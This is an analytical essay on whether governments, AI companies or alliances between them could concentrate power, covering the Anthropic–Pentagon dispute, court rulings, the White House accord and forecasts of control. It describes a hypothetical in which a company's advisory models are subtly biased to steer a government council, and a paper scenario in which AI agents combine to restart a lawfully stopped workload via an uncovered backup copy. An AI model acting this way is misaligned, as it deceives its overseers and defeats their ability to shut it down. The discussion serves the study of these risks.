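Government command, company capture of the government, and an alliance between the two can all look like an ordinary contract from outside. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether each side could replace the other, and how fast. If the government could switch suppliers in a month and the company could not survive without its permission, the government is in command. If the government would need years to find another supplier and the company could manage without the government, the company has probably captured it or soon could. If neither could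 replace the other, they have to bargain and may become allies.

Whether a switch is fast enough depends on how long each side can wait. Suppose an air force can operate safely for three months without an AI model. If moving to a new one takes two months, its supplier's threat to leave is weak. If the move takes a year, the supplier can demand a great deal.

The test measures bargaining power, so it can't show what either side intends. Officials may also get the answer wrong, especially if they ask the supplier's own AI. And a government that can easily replace one developer may be unable to replace all of them if they coordinate.

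### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance laws had not anticipated AI. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or switch off a model the Pentagon was already using.

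On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, using powers that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude.

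The Pentagon could replace Anthropic. Hegseth said in the February meeting that it had many other vendors. Albon (2025) had named three of them the previous summer in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*: Google, OpenAI and xAI. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's internal AI portal at the end of August 2026.

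But the change took longer than planned. The Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August, according to a BBC story relayed in the Korean news article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). It stopped using Claude only around the start of October, about seven months after Trump's order, because the model was part of several systems, including a Palantir platform that sorts and analyses intelligence. That delay was tolerable in 2026, but if AI progress became ten times faster, a supplier could make almost six years' worth of progress at the old pace while the Pentagon was switching to another.

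Anthropic could not replace the government, though it could have survived losing its Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years. Hegseth's wider ban was much more dangerous, and the company estimated that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, are also military contractors. If they had followed the ban literally, Anthropic might have been unable to run its models.

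The government was in the stronger position, but it may have found some of Anthropic's work harder to replace than the rest. In March a judge suspended the ban. In April, according to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, Anthropic's model with unusual hacking abilities. Mythos probably had few substitutes at the time, unlike a model for summarising intelligence reports, which several companies could provide.

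### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given it no fair chance to respond. The government's threats also contradicted each other, since Hegseth had proposed treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei wrote that they were "very close" to a deal. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

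On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the two cases involved different laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law in the Washington case covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product in a way that denies its function. The majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not alter a model the Pentagon already had, but it trained its own values into each new version, and the Pentagon would eventually need new versions.

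Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" referred to deception, because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage", and that it did not cover a company that openly enforced the limits in its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same treatment.

The majority's reasoning could apply to any developer, because all of them shape their models' behaviour in training. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, which is equally true of the technology of Anthropic's competitors. The reasoning also makes it riskier for developers to build AI systems that would refuse to help with a coup, because training a model to refuse some of a president's orders, even unlawful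 ones, gives the Pentagon an argument for excluding the developer.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

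### Coercion or a veto?

One interpretation is that a state coerced a developer. Switching suppliers would have been normal, but the government also tried to stop thousands of private companies from dealing with Anthropic, and Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. Lin found no legal basis for the wider boycott. The government had also accepted the two limits for about two years and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance during that time.

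The other reading is that a developer claimed a veto over a state. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, recalled Anthropic saying in December 2025 that officials would have to call it in real time for an exception to its limits. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, which news reports identified as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

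The worry about a veto is reasonable. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and few people would want a company to decide which lawful operations may go ahead during a war. But whether a contract condition amounts to a veto depends on whether the customer can go elsewhere. In February 2026 the Pentagon could use another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch, so the coercion reading fits this dispute better. If Anthropic had been thirty months ahead of its rivals, the same two limits would have been close to a real veto, and it could have added others unrelated to safety.

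The dispute may also affect which developers the government works with. A government can choose the supplier whose model refuses least, and if it also punishes refusals, other suppliers have a reason to comply. Procurement pressure could thus produce an alliance that neither side planned. However, Anthropic's exclusion met opposition from within the industry. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in the Washington case, as did several technology trade associations.

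### Compulsion and nationalisation

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The act lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders, but it is unclear whether it could force a company to retrain a model or supply a product on terms it has never offered. In April 1952 Harry Truman went further and seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to seize them, and he returned the mills. A seizure of AI developers would be much harder to challenge if Congress passed a law allowing it.

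A government that nationalised an AI developer would still need the developer's researchers, and it might have no one else who could tell whether a model had a secret loyalty. It would probably keep the same managers too, whereas a steel mill can keep working without its managers if the workers stay. The government would have full legal control, but the managers could still decide how to train the models and what to tell the minister.

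Nationalising every developer would also worsen the government's own test results. A government with four private suppliers can replace any one of them. If it merges them into one national project, it has no substitute, and the people who run that project become very hard to dismiss.

The number of people who can say no may therefore matter more for power concentration than who owns the company. A nationalised developer that answered to the legislature, the courts and the president could be safer than a private one. But a nationalised developer that answered only to the president would give the president both the capability and the instruments for a self-coup in a single organisation.

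### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals ruling, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the accord is a set of voluntary commitments and that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

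The government could replace any one of the developers on this list, but not all of them, and it would struggle to replace Nvidia, which makes most AI chips. None of the companies could replace the government. Both sides therefore have reason to bargain, and a voluntary agreement is a natural result.

How voluntary the accord is depends on what happens to a company that withdraws. The commitments have no legal force of their own, but the government had spent much of the year showing what it could do to a company that refused its terms. The accord could also help the companies. If the six largest influence the minimum standards, they might get rules that suit them and are expensive for smaller competitors.

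The accord resembles an alliance in that a president and a few executives made it without needing a vote in Congress. Nothing known about its contents suggests a plot, and safety teams and auditors are sensible requests. But a president can also stop enforcing such an agreement without Congress, perhaps in return for something else.

The value of audits will depend largely on who chooses the auditors and who reads their reports. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000 and approved accounts that hid huge debts. An auditor that an AI company selects and pays could be similarly reluctant to report problems. Auditors who can examine unreleased models and report to Congress as well as the White House could make the government less dependent on what the companies choose to tell it.

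### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the leading developers. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

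In his classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each existing firm while costing each customer a few dollars, so the firms lobby hard and the customers barely notice. Sacks's charge is plausible on this account, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new company can. Even if the rules cover only leading developers, a small company would have to meet them just as it became good enough to replace one of the leaders.

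The waiting period fits the charge less well, because it would hold back the company with the most to gain from moving fast. Suppose a new generation of models used to take ten months to build, and AI cuts this to one. If each generation has to wait three months before it can help build the next, the cycle takes four months, so progress is 2.5 times as fast as before instead of ten times. A three-month lead then equals 7.5 months of progress at the old pace instead of 30. The real effect would be smaller, because a company could keep working with its older models during the wait. Still, a company trying to capture the government would be unlikely to ask for this rule if it expected to be ahead.

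Evaluators working inside developers would also help the government judge when a supplier was becoming irreplaceable. Permanent evaluators with legal access could report much sooner than METR did, provided they did not come to identify with the company they were watching.

A stronger objection than Sacks's is that the plan could give the government too much power over developers. The administration that called Anthropic a security risk after a contract dispute could decide whose training runs were too risky. It could threaten to block a developer that refused to remove its model's limits, and the public might never learn of the threat. In his June essay, Amodei wanted to limit this power to four specific risks. That would help, but officials usually have a lot of freedom to judge whether a risk exists, and the Washington court was reluctant to question their judgement about national security.

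### China's government and its developers

China's government has much more control over its developers. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. At the end of June, the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York despite regulators' concerns. Within days, the regulators ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and they later fined the company about $1.2 billion. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and keep their models' answers in line with "core socialist values".

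The Chinese government could replace a developer fairly easily because several Chinese companies make comparable models. Some publish their models' weights, so a ministry could keep using a model even after closing the company that built it. The developers could not easily leave, since most of their staff, data centres and customers are in China. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position would have little hope of publicly refusing the army, suing the defence minister and winning in even one court.

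But the Chinese government can't build the best models without these companies, and it wants the economic growth they bring. After years of government pressure on the technology industry, Xi Jinping held a televised meeting in February 2025 with its leaders, including Jack Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek. Power over executives also doesn't guarantee control of their companies' models. Officials can detain a founder in a day, but that wouldn't help them find a hidden loyalty that an engineer had trained into a model the army was using.

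An alliance between a country's leader and an AI developer would be easier to form in China than in the United States, and much more one-sided. The US government is closer to China's in this respect than it was before 2026, because a US court has accepted that a supplier can be a security risk if it limits lawful uses of its product. The remaining difference is that American companies can still challenge being labeled a security risk, and judges disagree about such cases.

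### A council that loses control without a coup

80,000 Hours imagines a scenario in which a government takes command of its AI developers and one of them ends up in control. In 2029 a company called Apex AI is the first to automate AI research, and its rivals follow within months. The US government puts all American AI development under Project Fortress because it fears China. The project is run by a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

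By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with a rival, Paradox AI, because together they would control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models predict that blocking the merger would cause an economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, so the president drops the idea. The models run on Apex's technology and are subtly biased towards Apex, and less advanced systems can't detect the bias. By 2035 the executives could openly seize control of the council, but they don't need to because they already get the decisions they want.

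Apex could win most votes with only three of the nine seats. In a simple model, its three members always vote together, and each of the other six independently has a 50% chance of agreeing with them. Apex needs two of those six for a majority, and it gets them about 89% of the time. If the other members are sceptical and each agrees only 30% of the time, Apex still wins about 58% of votes. If its AI advisers then persuade them enough to raise that 30% to 50%, Apex again wins about 89%. Real members would not vote independently, and the other six might unite against Apex, though that is less likely if they all rely on advice from its systems.

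By the replacement test, control passed from the government to Apex when the government merged Apex's rivals into the same project. In 2029 the government could still have replaced Apex with a rival that was only months behind. The merger removed that best remaining substitute, and the government also gave Apex the work that would be hardest to hand to anyone else. Officials took the decisive step because they wanted more control over AI, and nobody openly broke the law or sent soldiers anywhere.

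Which of the two was the main source depends on which of the five meanings of "main source" is used. The developer supplied the capability and ended up in control, while the government created most of the instruments. It is hard to say that anyone started a seizure of power.

The story depends on several people failing to notice or act for six years. Paradox would have strong reasons to expose Apex's bias before agreeing to merge, and Congress could ask why one company supplied all the council's advice. The council could also put each important question to models from two competing developers and investigate when the answers differed. This would take little effort in 2029, but after the merger both answers would come from the same company.

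### When a lawful order to stop does not work

A government may also wrongly believe that it could switch off a company's AI. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes how this could happen even if officials kept their legal powers and owned the hardware. In its scenario, the executive branch has lawfully stopped a dangerous AI workload in a data centre where five AI agents do jobs such as scheduling, cyber defence and keeping services running. None of the agents can undo the stop alone, but one can create a backup copy that the order does not cover, and another can then start the copy.

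Sahoo and Shenk check all 31 possible groups of these agents and find that 10 could restart the stopped workload. They also consider four emergency powers, each approved by a different office for good reasons. No single power is dangerous, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations are. An official who reviewed each agent or power separately would find nothing wrong.

These numbers don't measure how likely such a failure is. Sahoo and Shenk invented the data centre, chose the permissions and worked out the results by hand, without code or an experiment. Their agents follow fixed rules and have no goals, and the analysis does not show that anyone would gain political power. It does establish the modest logical point that permissions can be safe one at a time but unsafe together. It also distinguishes human control of AI from control by the lawful government, which people often confuse. A company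 might still have full control of its AI agents after the government had lost control of them, so evidence that humans can stop an AI system does not show that the people with lawful authority over it can.

For the replacement test, this means a government should practise switching off or replacing a supplier before it needs to. The Pentagon learned how many of its systems contained Claude only by removing it, and it did so with a cooperative supplier and plenty of time. Sahoo and Shenk recommend a shutdown mechanism that also covers copies and successors and keeps everything off if part of the system fails. Such a mechanism would make it harder to restart systems that should be running, which could be dangerous in a hospital or an air-defence network. The switch that Amodei wants judges to have over autonomous weapons would need similar coverage, because a president could order more drones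 if it disabled only those already on the army's register.

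## Estimates of who would end up in control

Few people have tried to estimate how likely a company, a government or an alliance of the two is to take control. In *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a researcher at EuroSafeAI guesses that perhaps a dozen people work full-time on extreme power concentration. Because the researcher is unsure how large the danger is, the paper maps it instead of forecasting it.

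nonplus did forecast it, in the essay that attributes most of the danger to heads of government. The essay came out on 26 November 2026 through Forethought's newsletter, but the numbers are one person's judgement.

### A 23% chance of rule by fewer than 25 people

nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Two routes contribute the most. In one, labelled A1, an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, labelled D2, the elected leader of a democracy forms an alliance with a top AI company. The routes through a company leader come to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total.

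The 23% estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and that researchers have a 50% chance of solving alignment if it does, would multiply 23% by 0.8 and 0.5 to get about 9%. They would then add the chance that a small group takes control in some other way, such as with AI that falls short of superintelligence.

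Assuming that superintelligence will be developed probably makes companies look more dangerous relative to governments. If AI stops improving well before that point, a ruler could still use surveillance and drones to become very hard to remove, but a company would have little chance of overpowering a state. A forecast that also covered futures without superintelligence might therefore give governments a larger share than nonplus does.

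The estimate is also about control of humanity's whole future. It probably excludes a dictator who used AI to become impossible to overthrow at home while other powerful countries stayed free. Forethought's report on coups, though, is mostly about seizing a single country. Permanent dictatorship in one country seems easier to achieve than world control, and it is where heads of government have their clearest advantage.

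### Where to count an alliance

nonplus writes that routes "involving an AI company leader only add up to about 8%", which can mean two things. Perhaps the 8% covers company leaders acting alone, and alliances with a head of government are separate. Or perhaps it covers every route in which a company leader takes part, including alliances, and "only" just means that 8% is not much.

The first reading is more likely, because nonplus explains the low figure by saying that a company has to get past its own government. A company partnered with the head of that government would not face this obstacle.

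The choice can change which side has the higher estimate. As an illustrative assumption, the table assigns 5 of the 23 percentage points to alliances and the rest to governments acting without a company leader.

| Who takes control | If the 8% is companies alone | If the 8% includes alliances |
|---|---|---|
| Company leader alone | 8 | 3 |
| Alliance | 5 | 5 |
| Government without a company leader | 10 | 15 |

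On the first reading, where the 8% is companies alone, the ranking depends on who gets the blame for alliances. Governments lead by 15 points to 8 if they get all the blame and by 12.5 to 10.5 if it is split equally, but companies lead by 13 to 10 if they get all the blame. In that last case, companies lead as long as alliances make up more than 3.5 points. On the second reading, governments lead by 15 to 8 even if companies get all the blame for alliances.

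Neither way of assigning the blame is obviously right, because either partner could end up in control by betraying the other.

The conditions for an alliance between the president and AI companies exist in the United States. Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, describes their fortunes as so closely tied that neither could disown a failure. But betting together on economic growth is very different from plotting to end elections, which most of the companies' leaders would presumably refuse to do.

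### How far to trust the numbers

nonplus describes the ranges around these figures as wide and explains that they mix gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are themselves more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts like this can expose inconsistencies. For example, someone might find that their overall figure makes sense only if governments almost never notice what companies are doing. But the model can't supply evidence that its inputs lack.

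Small errors in the inputs can also compound into a large error in the result. An invented model of how a company could take control might have four steps: the company gets a large enough lead (60%), its leaders keep the best AI for themselves (60%), they try to take control (50%), and the government fails to stop them (45%). Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the overall chance, about 8%. Raising all four inputs by a fifth, to 72%, 72%, 60% and 54%, roughly doubles the result to 17%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of a company getting such a lead is 60% or 72%.

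If the 8 points are separate from the other 15, doubling them to 16 raises the total to 31% and the companies' share of it from about 35% to about 52%, which would make companies the main source by a small margin. If the estimate for governments is too high, a smaller increase would close the gap. Raising the company figure by 37% and lowering the rest by 27% makes both about 11 points. These are small revisions for a forecast about events that may be decades away.

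Forecasters usually start from a base rate, or how often similar things have happened before. There is no base rate for control of the whole world because nobody has ever had it, and the closest substitutes support different answers. Armies and heads of government have carried out hundreds of coups, while no large company seems to have overthrown its own country's government and ruled in its place. This record favours governments as the main source of power concentration. But it comes from a time when every coup needed human soldiers and no company could gain thirty months of progress on its rivals in a single quarter.

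We have slightly better evidence about heads of government than about chief executives. The record of presidents trying to evade term limits gives us a rough idea of how many leaders want more power than the law allows. We have no similar figure for chief executives, because very few have had a realistic chance of ruling a country. The company estimate therefore depends more on guesses about character. There are also so few leading AI companies that one unusually ambitious or scrupulous person could make the average irrelevant.

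### Why the limit of 25 matters

The limit of 25 people is arbitrary, as any such number would be. The Chinese Communist Party's Politburo had 25 members in 2017 and 24 in 2022. If its members shared control of the future equally, rule by the 2022 Politburo would count towards the 23%, but rule by the 2017 Politburo would not. In practice Xi Jinping has far more power than the other members, so one would also have to decide whether the whole Politburo or Xi alone was in control.

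With a limit of 1,000, the estimate would include a ruling party's wider leadership and large groups of officials, executives and investors who governed together. This limit would probably add fewer cases of executives seizing power through secret loyalties, because hundreds of people would find it hard to keep a secret. However, it might add cases in which the main shareholders of AI companies became rich enough to dictate policy without a coup. It is hard to say whether the estimate would rise more for governments or for AI developers.

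A group larger than 25 could still be much too small. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that roughly 10,000 to a million people should hold power if the aim is a near-best future, assuming that they differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen people do. A larger group allows deals between people who value different things and probably improves their reflection on what is worth doing, but it also makes conflict and coordination failures more likely. The estimate leaves out other objections to concentrated power, such as its unfairness. By the paper's standard, rule by 1,000 people would be a very bad outcome, but nonplus's 23% does not include it.

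Stead and Hobbs set two conditions: most people lose their power, and they cannot get it back. These conditions are harder to quantify, but under them 24 rulers and 26 rulers are not different kinds of danger.

Estimates can easily differ by more than a factor of two depending on which outcome they cover. In *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a LessWrong writer is more than 50% confident that the current course leads by default to stable autocracy. This doesn't contradict nonplus, since a stable autocracy could have a ruling class of thousands and might not control the whole world. The writer's own simulation suggests that it will be too late to prevent this after about 2027, though the writer expects the post to be wrong in several ways.

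### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, held over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts rated 24 risks from AI over the next five years and put power centralisation among the five most severe.

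The experts also estimated each risk on the assumption that people took practical measures against it. Power centralisation was one of only five risks to which they still gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Competition between AI developers or states was not one of these, although it had also been among the five most severe risks without new measures, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe. The experts therefore seem to have thought power centralisation would be harder to prevent than many other risks.

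This 10% is not comparable with nonplus's 23%. It covers five years instead of a century, and its threshold for catastrophe is much lower. An outcome could qualify by killing more than a million people, costing more than $100 billion, or doing intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output of $110 trillion, and an AI monopoly could do that much damage by overcharging its customers, without gaining political control. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

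The survey also didn't ask whether companies or governments would be in control. Its 24 risks come from a catalogue that Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, and his colleagues had compiled from 74 earlier frameworks. The catalogue describes power centralisation, roughly, as AI concentrating power and resources in particular groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI systems. Both a developer and a government that buys from one fit this description.

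Across the 24 AI risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by who can act, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The answers are therefore relevant to where prevention would be most effective, but they do not favour either developers or governments. They also do not necessarily identify the source of a harm, because an organisation can be well placed to prevent one that somebody else causes.

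### Why people disagree about AI risk

Forecasters disagree on the numbers, and Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the kind of disagreement involved. They used interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Several language models extracted 1,943 conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and two people checked the results for thirty speakers. Each premise was labelled as a current fact, a forecast, a belief about causes, a definition or a value.

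The study then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on three topics. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, the two conclusions were incompatible. The two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Definitions and values mattered much more in arguments about whether AI companions are good for people.

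Power concentration was not one of the three topics, and podcast guests are not a random sample of experts. However, LeCun's argument relies partly on a relevant premise. He expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for any single actor to keep a decisive advantage. If he is right, the case that developers are the main source of power concentration would be much weaker, because it requires one company to stay far ahead. The case that heads of government are the main source would be largely unaffected, because a president can automate an army without a supplier that is far ahead of its rivals.

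Cotra and nonplus also seem to disagree mainly about forecasts and causes, particularly whether a government would act before a company became too strong. Evidence, such as a successful government drill in shutting down a data centre, could narrow their disagreement.

But a large part of the dispute over the main source is about definitions, which evidence can't resolve. Two people could accept every number in the table above and still name different main sources, because one blames companies for alliances and the other blames governments. They might not notice why they disagree. Koçak and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, and that speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated.

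### What would change the estimates most

The company estimate depends most on how reliably a government would stop a company that tried to take over. If governments would stop 60% of attempts rather than 80%, then 40% would succeed rather than 20%, which doubles the risk.

The speed of AI progress matters nearly as much. Suppose the company routes have a 16% chance of success if progress becomes extremely fast and a 4% chance if it doesn't. Someone who thinks there is a one in three chance of extremely fast progress should then give the company routes an 8% chance overall, while someone who thinks the chance is two in three should give them 12%. These two people could agree completely about how companies and governments would behave, and reach different estimates only because they disagree about how quickly research can speed up.

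The estimate for governments depends heavily on whether an autocracy can overtake the democracies. If that route accounted for 6 percentage points of the total risk, and a lasting shortage of advanced chips in China halved it, the total would fall from 23% to 20%. The companies' share of the total would rise from 35% to 40%, even though no company had become more dangerous. The share is therefore a poor guide to whether the risk is growing or shrinking.

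Reducing the risk from one route can increase the risk from another. A government might stop a dangerous company by taking it over, which could leave the president with both the army and the best AI. If nationalisation prevented 4 of the 8 points of company risk, but the president seized power in a quarter of those cases, the total risk would fall by only 3 points. If the president seized power in three-quarters of them, the total would fall by just 1 point, because the other 3 would have moved from the company to the government.

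## What treating the state as a threat adds to risk analysis

In a state-centred account of AI risk, the people who run a state might themselves use AI to cause a catastrophe. Most people who list catastrophic AI risks usually treat the state as either a regulator that could make AI safer or a racer that might rush out unsafe AI for fear of a rival. If a government stopped a dangerous AI company by taking it over, they would count this as a safeguard that had worked.

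### Where the state appears in lists of AI risks

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI systems that escape human control. It presents states mainly as competitors that automate their militaries too fast and, in its recommendations, as regulators. But it also describes "top-down" misuse. Governments afraid of terrorists using AI might put everyone under surveillance and restrict AI to a trusted minority, which could lead to permanent totalitarian rule.

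This worry had little effect on the remedies that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. They recommend four measures against malicious use: biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous models, research on detecting misuse, and legal liability for developers. They want a balance between access to AI and governments' surveillance powers, but none of the four measures limits what a government may do. To counter an AI race, they recommend public control of general-purpose AI, which would give governments more power.

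The more recent *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Grey and Segerie name nation states among the possible misusers of AI and discuss state surveillance in some detail. Yet they put power concentration under systemic risks, which they define as threats "no single actor intended". That definition fits a market that drifts towards monopoly, but it doesn't fit a self-coup planned by a president. Grey and Segerie accept that many risks fit several categories, but they chose these categories to show where to intervene, and restraining a president requires very different measures from breaking up a monopoly.

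Governments at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Advisers were nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but the experts who wrote the report had full control of its content. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists the report's risk categories as malicious use (crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions and systemic risks. IISD's summary has no separate category for a government using AI against its own people, though this could fall under manipulation or the systemic risk to human autonomy.

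Risk analyses still often treat states as competitors in a race. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about races between "AI developers or state-like actors". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn the United States that racing China could mean being overtaken, starting a war, or losing control of superintelligent AI. Their three risks don't include what an American government might do to Americans after winning.

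Treating the state only as a protector can also affect how people measure safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a gap G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to monitor and interrupt them. The formula is only shorthand, since nobody has a scale for either term. By this definition, the gap narrows whenever a government gets better at controlling AI. Better government control reduces the danger from a rogue system, but it may increase the risk that a president could make every model in the country obey him.

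### New variables and warning signs

The simplest thing a state-centred account adds is another actor to worry about. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that a country's enemies could take control of its automated army, but so could people at the companies that built it or the politicians already in charge. Analysts can then ask about a government what they already ask about terrorists, such as what it could do with a given model and who could stop it. The answers depend on facts that no test of an AI model would reveal:

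- Regime type affects who gets into office and whether anyone can remove them.
- Administrative capacity determines how well officials can find, tax and move people. Better administration helped formerly Prussian towns deport more Jews, and AI could give a badly run state similar abilities.
- Officials' freedom to refuse depends on what happens to a soldier or clerk who disobeys an unlawful order, and on whether an AI replacement would disobey too.
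- Succession is what happens when a ruler dies or a term of office ends.

Hendrycks and colleagues observe that totalitarian regimes have often fallen at vulnerable moments such as a dictator's death, and that AI could provide continuity through them. Suppose, for illustration, that a dictatorship has a 1% chance of falling in any ordinary year, and an extra 30% chance whenever a ruler dies, which happens every twenty years. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.7⁵, or about 6%. If AI removed the extra risk from a ruler's death, that chance would rise to 37%. If AI also made coups and uprisings ten times rarer, it would be about 90%. A forecast of whether such a regime will arise by 2030 would not measure how long it would last.

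80,000 Hours points out that a longer dictatorship might be milder, because rulers whom nobody could remove would have less reason to torture dissidents, and AI might make their subjects rich. It does not find this very reassuring, because spite and fanaticism would remain. People would also lose the ability to correct their rulers' mistakes. Grey and Segerie note that the abolition of slavery and votes for women both required a shift in who held power.

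Treating the state as a threat also adds warning signs that safety tests on models could miss. Developers look for danger mainly by testing what their models can do. Someone worried about the state would also watch for a leader who replaces judges and generals with loyalists, tries to abolish term limits, or lets nobody outside the executive see how the army's AI was trained.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that Congress cannot foresee all the choices involved in building AI for the government, but that it would be unwise to rely on the executive's good faith instead. The title refers to the US Senate's power to approve treaties and senior appointments. A similar vote on military AI would force someone to explain in public whose orders the AI would follow, though the vote would be a weak check if the president's party controlled the Senate.

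### Who gains from each safeguard

Treating the state as a threat matters in practice mainly because a safeguard against one actor can strengthen another. To illustrate this, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates how much of each risk would remain under four broad strategies. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

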